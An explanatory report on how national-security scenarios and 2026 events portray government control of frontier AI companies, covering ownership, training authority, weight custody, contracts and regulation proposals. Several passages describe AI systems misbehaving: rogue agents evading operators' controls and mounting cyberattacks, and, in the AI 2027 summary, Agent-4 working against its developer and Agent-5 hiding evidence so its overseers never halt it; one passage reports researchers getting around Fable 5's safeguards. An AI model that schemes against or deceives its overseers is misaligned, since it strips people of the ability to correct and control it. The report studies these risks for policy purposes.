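# How national-security scenarios portray government control of frontier AI companies

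## What government control of an AI company can mean

Security scenarios about advanced AI are written stories or role-played exercises meant to prepare officials for a crisis. The crisis usually begins with something a private company has built or lost, so each scenario has to include some relationship between that company and the state. These relationships range from friendly consultation to seizure. Commentators tend to call the seizure end of this range "nationalization" and the whole range "government control", but both terms cover several powers that a government can hold separately.

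### The companies, and why a state would want a say in them

A frontier AI company is a private firm that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Training runs for a long time on a very large cluster of chips and produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard counts three or four private organizations able to build such models and compares them to heavy industry, because they control land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines as well as computers. Some of them are part of much larger corporations. Cheng and Katzke (2024) point out in *Soft Nationalization* that Google and Meta have closely integrated their AI divisions with the rest of the business, so a government that wanted only the AI division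 would first have to separate it.

The most immediate motive for government control is cyber operations. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). By early June the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, according to press reports cited in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026).

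The security scenarios add other dangers. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) deal with biological weapons in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) worry about theft by rival states and doubt that competing companies will protect their models well enough unprompted. In the exercise that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players learn a week later that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) take up the fear of losing a race in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, where players respond to a $200 billion Chinese program to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve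 months. AGI roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary.

These motives call for different powers. A government worried about theft needs some control over who can access the weights, while one worried about an accident needs the power to halt a training run. An agency that wants the model for its own cyber operations needs access and the freedom to use it as it chooses, and may not care who owns the company.

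### Four kinds of control

Ownership is the most familiar kind of control. Owners appoint the board and collect the profits, and a government can become a part owner without taking over the company. The Trump administration bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and The Cairo Review notes that in early June 2026 the president showed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies. A minority stake does not necessarily give the government any say over what a company trains. In reply to a reader's comment on *Soft Nationalization*, a co-author argued that the government could gain significant control over national-security uses of AI with little or no ownership, and that it was then unclear what ownership would add.

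Government control can also include the separate power to decide when training starts and stops. This power matters because a model can be dangerous before its release, for instance when the company's own staff use it, and a regulator who sees only finished products would act too late to address that danger.

Control can also mean custody of a model's weights. A government and a company can each hold a complete copy of the same model, so the state can acquire one without taking away the company's. Cloud providers can also be involved in custody, because AI companies rent computing from them. The Cairo Review says that Amazon Web Services reportedly alerted officials to a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of its Mythos 5 model, and suggests that cloud providers may become something close to regulators.

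The last kind, the decision on release and use, covers whether the public gets the model and what the government may do with it. Anthropic and the US government disagreed over both in 2026, though neither dispute was about who owned the company. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. Later the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, which Anthropic thought was unjustified.

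### When a project counts as government-led

Most writers define "control" loosely. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, needed a more precise definition so that forecasters could attach probabilities to it. The eleven participants in its workshop gave an average chance of 34 percent that a government-led project will build the first "AIR-10", an AI system that speeds up the work of leading AI research teams tenfold, counting only research on algorithms and model designs. In principle, judges could test for this by blindly comparing the work of teams given ten weeks without any AI newer than 2022 with the work of teams given one week with the new system. The report acknowledges that this experiment may never be run, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide.

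A project is government-led, on their definition, if it passes two tests:

1. The government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
2. The government acquires the finished model, and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

Formal authority to start and stop the work is enough to meet the first test, even if a company does all of it and officials don't choose the data or the technical settings. To meet the second, the government must have its own copy of the model, though not necessarily the only one, and be free to deploy it as it sees fit. Regulating what the company does with the model would not be enough. Ownership is not part of either test.

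Two invented cases in the IAPS report show how strict the two tests are. In one, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and can force a halt if the president worries about safety or security. The president never does, and the company trains and deploys its model unhindered. This case fails the second test because the government ends up without a model. The report does not fault it on the first, so a power that nobody uses apparently still counts. The first test is best read as requiring final authority over the run while it lasts, not the right to start it. A stricter reading would disqualify the other case, a project that a company starts and the government takes over halfway, which the report counts as government-led.

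In the other case, officials play no part in training, but the law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with certain characteristics, such as military importance. This arrangement fails the first test because the training run is over by the time the copy arrives, so officials can't stop it. That would matter a great deal to an official worried about accidents, but hardly at all to an intelligence agency looking for a tool.

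According to the paper, a combination of the two cases could also satisfy the whole definition. A power to halt training and a duty to hand over a copy might together make a project government-led, even though neither takes shares from the company's owners.

### Five forms of a government-led project

Anderson-Samways and Delaney divide government-led projects into five forms. In a consortium, the government coordinates two or more AI developers, private, public or both, in one centralized project. The other four forms involve a single developer. A government lab runs the project from beginning to end. The government must own most of the lab, or government officials must make up most of its management or board. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would qualify because the Department of Energy owns it, although a private partner operates it. In nationalization, a private company begins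 the project and a government lab finishes it. The transfer may include the whole company, only the team and its resources, or only the partly trained model weights. A private contractor does all the work under a contract it accepted voluntarily. Under legal compulsion, a company also does all the work itself, but the law forces it to.

The borders between these forms can be odd because they depend on when the government takes over. If it takes over a company before the decisive training run begins, the project counts as a government lab. A takeover during the run counts as nationalization. If the takeover comes even a day after the run ends, the project does not count as government-led, because the company made the decisions about training.

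Under this classification, the line between contract and compulsion depends on how the company first came to agree. Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. If a company signs willingly and the president later uses the Act to prioritize the order, the company still counts as a private contractor. The arrangement becomes compulsion only if a legal instrument forces the company to accept the contract. Without such an instrument, an agreement made under pressure still counts as "voluntary", even if the company signed because it feared something worse.

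### The arrangements side by side

Several arrangements in the security scenarios involve less government control than a government-led project. Mitch and colleagues, for example, describe security standards for high-risk developers, set by Congress and backed by a regulator that can suspend a company's operations. The table lists these weaker arrangements first, then the five IAPS forms. Its entries describe the typical case, and a particular contract or law could change any of them.

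| Arrangement | Who owns the company | Who decides when training starts and stops | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary partnership | Private owners | Company | Company; government testers may get early access | Company, often after consulting officials |
| Contract for a finished model | Private owners | Company | Company, sometimes with a copy on government systems | Company for the public; the contract for government use |
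| Security clearances and protection of weights | Private owners | Company | Company, under government rules on staff and storage | Company, within limits on who may have access |
| Enforced security standards | Private owners | Company, unless the regulator suspends operations | Company, to a standard the government sets | Company, unless the regulator suspends operations |
| Private contractor for the whole project | Private owners | Government | Government; company may keep a copy | Government for its own copy; the contract for the company's |
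| Consortium | Private owners, the government or both | Government | Government; members may keep copies | Government for its own copy; project terms for the rest |
| Legal compulsion | Private owners | Government | Government; company may keep a copy | Government for its own copy; the legal order for the company's |
| Government lab | Government, or private owners with officials in charge | Government | Government | Government |
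| Nationalization midway | Government after the transfer, at least of the project or the weights | Company at first, then government | Government after the transfer | Government |

A contract to buy access to a model is easy to confuse with a contract to build one, and a press release might call both partnerships. When the Pentagon buys access to a model that a company has already trained, the company has made every decision about training, so the purchase fails the first IAPS test. A company concedes far more when it agrees to build a model for the government and officials decide when the training run starts and stops.

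Governments can also use several of these forms of control at once. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of policy measures, from oversight of daily operations to share purchases. They expect the US government to combine them as its worries grow, a process they call soft nationalization.

### The documents and their authors

Defense analysts at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, wrote the exercises about rogue agents, biological weapons and the Chinese moonshot. The exercises mostly have current and former officials and other analysts play the president's senior security advisers. According to Mitre and Predd in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, RAND started the initiative behind the exercises in December 2023 to work out how the US government should respond to the possible arrival of AGI. Smith and colleagues write for policymakers, AI policy researchers and the public. Their degrees are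 in law, philosophy, chemistry and electrical engineering, so "defense analyst" describes their employer and subject better than their training. RAND also produced the study of security standards by Mitch and colleagues, which is for policymakers and industry leaders. Another RAND work, *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (2026), by Cibralic, Predd and Girven, covers what businesses and civil society can do about risks that governments alone are unlikely to manage in time.

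*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) is a national-security agenda written for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. Philip Zelikow directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and his co-authors include Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Jason Matheny, then head of RAND. Also in 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

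The other authors work outside the defense world and provide a contrast. Anderson-Samways and Delaney wrote for people who work on AI policy, but the five policy experts on their panel had between them worked at the Defense Department, the CIA, an intelligence research agency, an Energy Department laboratory and the public-sector arms of two AI companies. Cheng and Katzke wrote for AI safety researchers as part of the work of Convergence Analysis, a research group. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares company, national and allied projects, are AI governance research. The Cairo Review's essay is commentary for readers interested in foreign affairs.

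Former OpenAI researchers led the two best-known scenarios, both written for a general audience. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, the government forms a close partnership with the leading American company by 2027 and takes control of its key decisions on training and deployment.

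## Voluntary partnership between government and company

In a voluntary partnership, the company stays private, decides for itself what to train and release, and helps the government for its own reasons. No law obliges it to cooperate, and in principle it can stop. Both sides give up less than under any other arrangement in the security scenarios. Voluntary partnership was official US policy in 2026, though events that year cast considerable doubt on how voluntary the cooperation was.

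### What each side offers

The company lets officials examine and test a model before its release and makes the people who built it available to them. Officials need those people's help because examining a finished model reveals little about how it was trained. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, companies that join the current US scheme may face probing questions about the design of their models, the training data and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

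In return, the state can offer money, quicker energy permits, data that only it holds, and help against spies. In its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, SCSP, a technology and national-security think tank, urged the government to fund several AGI "moonshots" side by side to acquire AGI for national security. SCSP argued that the country could afford more than one because AGI doesn't depend on hardware alone. Help against spies is already policy. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that directs defense, energy and intelligence chiefs to work with industry to secure data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service thinks this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support.

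The government and the companies do not depend on each other equally. A company that declines a government test may lose nothing immediately. But as The Cairo Review points out, companies need the government's support for chips, power, permits, procurement and access to foreign markets, and officials who feel snubbed can be slow with any of these. Cooperation also creates a security risk, even for a company that joins partly for protection from spies. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details, once gathered in federal systems, could attract attackers.

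### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise deals directly with the bargain between government and company. RAND ran it six times, and Predd and colleagues published the results in October 2025. The exercise is part of a larger series. Rich Girven of RAND writes that the team ran nine scenarios a total of 52 times in about a year, for more than 1,400 player-hours. At two hours a run, that is thirteen or fourteen players each time, so six typical runs would have involved about eighty. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the players debate courses of action that their staffs have supposedly prepared, then make a recommendation to the president.

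In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that China has a $200 billion moonshot program. In the second, a leading American company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims amounts to AGI, and it asks the US government for direct support.

Participants debated what was holding American companies back. They often favored capital investment and looser energy regulation, and they saw chances to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework that would make it easier to collaborate with the companies as the technology grew more powerful, and they wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad much better.

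Whether this help made sense depended on two technical claims that participants had to judge but could not test. The Chinese timetable implied that AGI could be reached within a year. The American company said it had already reached AGI, but it was asking for aid at the time, which is a good reason for caution. Participants also defined AGI differently, which affected how much time they thought they had. For instance, if AGI means a system that passes a demanding test, the balance of power might not shift for years, but the president might have weeks if it means a system that can rapidly improve itself.

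Participants also disagreed about the first-mover advantage, the idea that whoever builds AGI first gains a lead. Those who believed in it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The belief also affected how seriously participants considered measures that might help American AI but destabilize relations with China. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American work or countering China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China.

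The help a company could expect therefore depended on a belief about the future that none of the participants could check. They seem to have seen the problem, because they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether an AGI lead would last. A company seeking permits and money would benefit if officials decided that it would.

RAND's key findings include neither legal compulsion nor takeover. This is probably largely because the company in the scenario voluntarily asks Washington for help. Participants don't have to deal with a company that refuses, or one that offers its model on terms the president dislikes. Girven describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction, so it would be unfair to criticize the exercise as a forecast. But it prepares participants only for working with a willing company, and they found even that hard.

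### The Commerce Department's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), could examine a claim like the one in the second turn. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI later joined. The Commerce Department published a web page about the additions and soon took it down, which The Cairo Review treats as a sign of how sensitive the subject had become.

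CAISI gets $10 million a year, substantially less than its British counterpart, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. A new director started in April 2026 and lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. By November the center had stopped publishing its regular safety assessments. Former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that politics would influence the findings.

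Head Topics is a news aggregator, and its account of a halt needs some qualification. Outsiders had lost the center's own regular assessments of the companies' models, but the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was still producing tests and guidance in October. One test, DualChem, which it developed with the company Scale AI, is a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tried it on roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that the center worked on with two security agencies, for incidents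 in which AI agents evade their operators' controls.

Making the tests compulsory would not solve the problem of capacity. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one proposed framework, examines a rule that would require a CAISI evaluation before every release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the company could go ahead anyway. The rule would therefore work only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new frontier model. The reviewers also doubt that officials could easily agree on what counts as a "critical safety incident". They point out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, nobody has settled which incidents companies must report.

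### The June 2026 executive order

The Trump administration set out its own version of a partnership on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which has a voluntary review of up to 30 days. An earlier draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review before release and formal authority for the government to evaluate frontier models, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order*. On May 21, Trump called off the signing because he thought the order might reduce America's advantage in AI. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders.

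Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies and, if so, give officials access to it for up to 30 days. The developer and the government can also choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early. The 30-day period comes before the release to those partners, which may be well before the public launch, although some news reports describe it simply as "30 days before release". The order gives officials no say over training, and it states that none of its provisions on frontier models authorize a mandatory license or permit.

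Several law firms warned their clients not to rely too heavily on the word "voluntary". Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* explains that because the test is classified, a developer may have to approach the government just to learn whether the scheme covers its model. Wilson Sonsini notes that the government has no deadline for answering and that a developer can do little to contest a designation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says that the review period, the class of trusted partners and a new clearinghouse for software flaws could become de facto requirements. For example, cautious customers might ask a company why it skipped the review.

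The Congressional Research Service raises the opposite worry, that the scheme will miss dangerous models. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The criteria are narrow in one respect, because the order bases the designation on cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was unremarkable at hacking would not qualify.

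The White House finalized the framework in early August, a few weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). In September it still had not released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The secrecy may suit the NSA, which has good reasons not to publish a hacking test, but it prevents outsiders from knowing what the companies agreed to or whether they can withdraw without penalty. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more broadly that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on faith in institutions, without evidence that others can verify.

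### The Fable 5 restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, a week after Trump signed the order. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the model had guardrails that blocked certain questions about cybersecurity and biological research. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, the government directed the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The directive was an export control, a rule that restricts who can have a sensitive technology. It also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

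eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Americans therefore lost access under a rule that was formally about foreigners. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*, a source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply and had never before mentioned a national security threat. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* reports that the Commerce Department imposed the controls. The same department runs the voluntary tests.

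The reported role of Amazon's cloud unit is unclear. Researchers at Amazon had used Fable 5 to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* presents this as the cause of the directive. Reuters reported more cautiously that Amazon had discussed security concerns with officials. According to AI News' *Anthropic Fable 5 Shutdown Raises Questions About U.S. AI Oversight*, the available reporting does not establish who started that conversation or how much it affected the decision. The safest conclusion is that a supplier with its own view of the risk was in contact with the government, which a two-party partnership does not account for.

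Anthropic complied but objected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senior officials in several calls that Amazon had found only a narrow way around the safeguards. The company argued that the demonstration had found minor flaws that were already known, and that other capable models, including its own older Claude Opus 4.8, could have found them too. If that's right, withdrawing Fable 5 protected nobody. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion, and the government published no evidence that would let others judge it. The restriction turned out to be temporary.

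Two Moonshots had prepared officials for a company whose claims they couldn't check. With Fable 5, the company also couldn't check the government's claim, and neither side had anywhere to take the disagreement. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and White House officials appear to have improvised the decision process. It predicts that the next dispute will strengthen the case for formal authority.

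Defenders of voluntary partnership can fairly point out that the June order's framework didn't exist yet; agencies had until August 1 to write it. With the framework in place, the NSA might have had the model for up to a month, and someone might have found the weakness before the launch. That would have been better than a letter on a Friday evening. But the order has no procedure for cases where officials find a weakness that the company considers trivial, which was the dispute over Fable 5.

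The order does not authorize a mandatory license, but it explicitly preserves the authority agencies already have by law, including export control. A company that cooperates fully can therefore still lose its product overnight. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls. Companies need the government for access to foreign markets, among other benefits, and the directive showed how quickly the government can withdraw that access.

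Several company executives reportedly now believe that the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation around big launches, regardless of the order's terms. The Cairo Review compares this to an informal pre-release review. A company that consults officials under these conditions hasn't strictly been forced to, but its consent is little evidence of what it would have done if refusal were safe. The situation also hurts the government, because foreign customers who fear another sudden cutoff have more reason to turn to open models that Washington can't switch off, many of them Chinese.

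### The White House accord of September 29

Relations between the companies and the government looked friendlier in the autumn. On September 12 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the blogger Alberto, Trump refused to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The same belief led participants in Two Moonshots to favor helping American companies go faster. But the company in RAND's game asked for help with a race, while the real companies asked Trump to slow one down.

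On September 29 the president and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Head Topics reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies' compliance.

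The accord had some substance. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI named four outside organizations to assess its systems and linked the plan to its commitments under the accord. Depending on the assessment, they can get unfinished models, source code and training data, and can talk to the researchers responsible. That is more access than government testers are known to get under the June order. One of the four, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and will test whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

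But OpenAI selected the assessors, signed the agreements with them and set out what each would examine. Another of the four, Goodfire, will work mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish its findings. California had also just sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is hard to tell how much of the new openness came from the accord and how much from the prospect of going to court.

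### A company asks for compulsion

Amodei had already concluded in June that voluntary testing wasn't enough. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted Trump's order to make tests mandatory. Qualified outsiders would test for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that his model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they fly. Anthropic's accompanying framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

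Axios reported this on June 10, two days before the government forced Anthropic to shut off Fable 5. Anthropic's protest was consistent with its earlier request for a known test and an independent tester, since the government had instead sent it a letter without an explanation. The episode shows why a company might prefer a law to a partnership, since under a law it would at least know in advance what the government could do and on what grounds.

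On November 30 Amodei went further in the second part of his essay. An Axios article republished by Ya Libnan lists his main proposals: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the companies, and government authority to block training as well as releases. He also wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, so that people have time to study it first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a qualified agency could extend the wait.

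A government power to block training would largely meet the first IAPS test for a government-led project but would not help meet the second, because the government would not acquire a model. Amodei is asking for a strong regulator, and the companies would stay private and keep their products.

Amodei wants a law because voluntary restraint puts the company that practices it at a disadvantage. Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it bars each new frontier model from most work on future models for 14 days. Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. Competition is a more fundamental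 problem for voluntary partnership than a bad-tempered dispute over one model, because a company would still have to worry about its competitors even if it and the government trusted each other completely.

That day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman also called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. In an interview that week, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no path forward without regulation. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement, according to the Axios article.

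Sacks, now co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the plan regulatory capture. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but the makers of small custom models can't. This is a good objection to any law that covers small models, though lawmakers could answer much of it by setting a high threshold. Safety advocates would dislike that answer because they worry about small models that anyone can download and modify. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi criticizes the plan as too weak. Amodei presents his principles as a minimum, but thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices woefully inadequate.

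Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raises the objection most relevant to government control. He calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure because, he argues, Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but never about how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy. The Fable 5 directive gives this objection some support, since officials used a drastic power without publishing their evidence. So does the fact that CAISSI, an obvious candidate for the qualified agency, had no permanent director in November.

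## The AI company as a defense contractor

A company that signs a contract with the Pentagon stays private and signs by choice, much like a company in a voluntary partnership. But the contract requires it to deliver something specific, and officials can withhold money or cancel the deal if it doesn't. By July 2025 the Pentagon had $200 million contracts with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and within a year it had blacklisted Anthropic.

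### How a contract gives the government control

A buyer usually controls what a contractor builds through the specification, the part of the contract that describes what the company must deliver. A navy can specify a ship's speed and range, but a general AI model is much harder to specify because nobody can list in advance everything it might do. The Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI described the work so broadly that the company was left to decide nearly everything about the model. OODA Loop's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* quotes the description, under which OpenAI was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for national-security problems in combat and administration.

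Payment gives officials more control because they can divide the work into milestones and pay only when the company reaches each one. Kundu reports in *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* that OpenAI was to receive $2 million of the $200 million immediately, so the government still held almost all the money when the work began.

The terms of use set out what the customer may do with the product. They hardly matter for a tank, which the army owns once it has paid. But a contract for AI can give the company control over the government, because the company normally keeps running or updating its model after the sale and can build the contract's limits into the software.

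Federal agencies can usually end a contract for their own convenience, even if the company has done nothing wrong. How much this threatens a company depends on its other customers. A shipyard that builds only warships has to please the navy. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth $200 million and that its sale of shares in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion. The sale brought in about 400 times the contract's value, so losing the contract alone would barely have hurt Anthropic.

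A contract also covers only the work it names, so the government gets no say over the company's other models, its other customers or the training runs the company funds itself, unless the company agrees. The government sometimes kept its dealings with Anthropic separate too. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in May 2026, two months after the blacklisting, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called the company's Mythos model "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. By June the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Mythos while the rest of the department was removing Anthropic's products.

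### OpenBrain's path from contractor to joint oversight

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from its first large defense contracts to a management committee shared with officials. Kokotajlo and his colleagues are forecasters and AI-safety researchers, not defense analysts. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and they offer the story as a prediction, not as advice. They say the part up to the end of 2026 is substantially better grounded than the rest. The contracting begins in that part, but nearly all of the government's gains from it come later.

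In AI 2027, the Defense Department quietly starts buying much more from OpenBrain in late 2026, for cyber operations, data analysis and research, but its procurement process slows the work down. In their notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues specify an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids many of the ordinary procurement rules, with a DX rating, the highest priority for defense orders. They say they are not at all confident about this choice and made it only to be concrete. The real Pentagon signed its contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic more than a year earlier than the scenario's late-2026 date.

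In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release its new model, Agent-2. According to the notes, about 200 employees and 50 officials know what it can do. In February the company presents the model to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the government's AI Safety Institute. It does so out of self-interest, because the executive branch is basically the only body that can still stop OpenBrain. The executive branch can also cut red tape, help with security, override state laws and perhaps slow down competitors.

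A cabinet member mentions nationalizing OpenBrain, and a staffer drafts a memo with options ranging from business as usual to a full takeover. The president's advisers from the technology industry warn that a takeover would ruin the company's productivity, so he only adds security requirements to its contract. These come too late to stop Chinese spies from stealing the model, and the White House then puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team. By May the contract also requires security clearances for everyone who works on the company's models.

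In August the White House orders OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further, and the government wiretaps employees to catch a spy. The story doesn't link either step to a term of the contract. By then, OpenBrain seems to obey more because it needs the president's goodwill than because of any agreement it had signed.

In October a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the latest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. After a public outcry, the White House amends the original contract to create an Oversight Committee made up of company leaders and several government employees. Officials consider replacing the chief executive with someone they trust, but back off when the company's employees protest.

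The agreement to buy software has thus become an agreement about who runs the company, though OpenBrain's owners have not sold any shares. AI 2027 doesn't explain who prevails if officials and executives on the committee disagree. If executives can outvote officials, the project would not meet the IAPS definition of a government-led project, which requires the government to decide when training starts and stops.

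In the darker of the story's two endings, the committee fails completely. Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, which works out what evidence would make the committee halt development and ensures that none appears. The committee gives it more autonomy. China, now three months behind, offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president nods when OpenBrain's leaders ask him why the country should stop while it is winning. Officials take part in decisions throughout, but they depend on the company's AI for much of what they know about it.

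### What happens to OpenBrain's rivals

The contract also affects companies that didn't sign it. In July 2027, OpenBrain's American competitors realize they are falling behind and lobby for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down. They fail because OpenBrain already has the president's support.

A month later the White House draws up a contingency plan in case China catches up. If necessary, it would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the competitors' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The leading Chinese company has 10 percent. *AI 2027* concedes in its notes that this would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other chief executives resisted, and suggests that the government might win the executives over by including them.

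In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, according to its notes, the leaders of OpenBrain's rivals don't sue, and they accept token payments for their computing power. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The most forceful measure in the story therefore depends on the consent of the people it is used against. *AI 2027* deserves credit for spelling this out, but because the rivals consent, it never shows what the Defense Production Act could do to a company that fights back.

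### The defense-industry model

The Cairo Review forecasts a less dramatic result, in which the leading American companies come to resemble the defense industry. They would be privately owned, but the public would depend on them. They would do classified work, need security clearances, face mandatory reporting, and give the government priority in a crisis.

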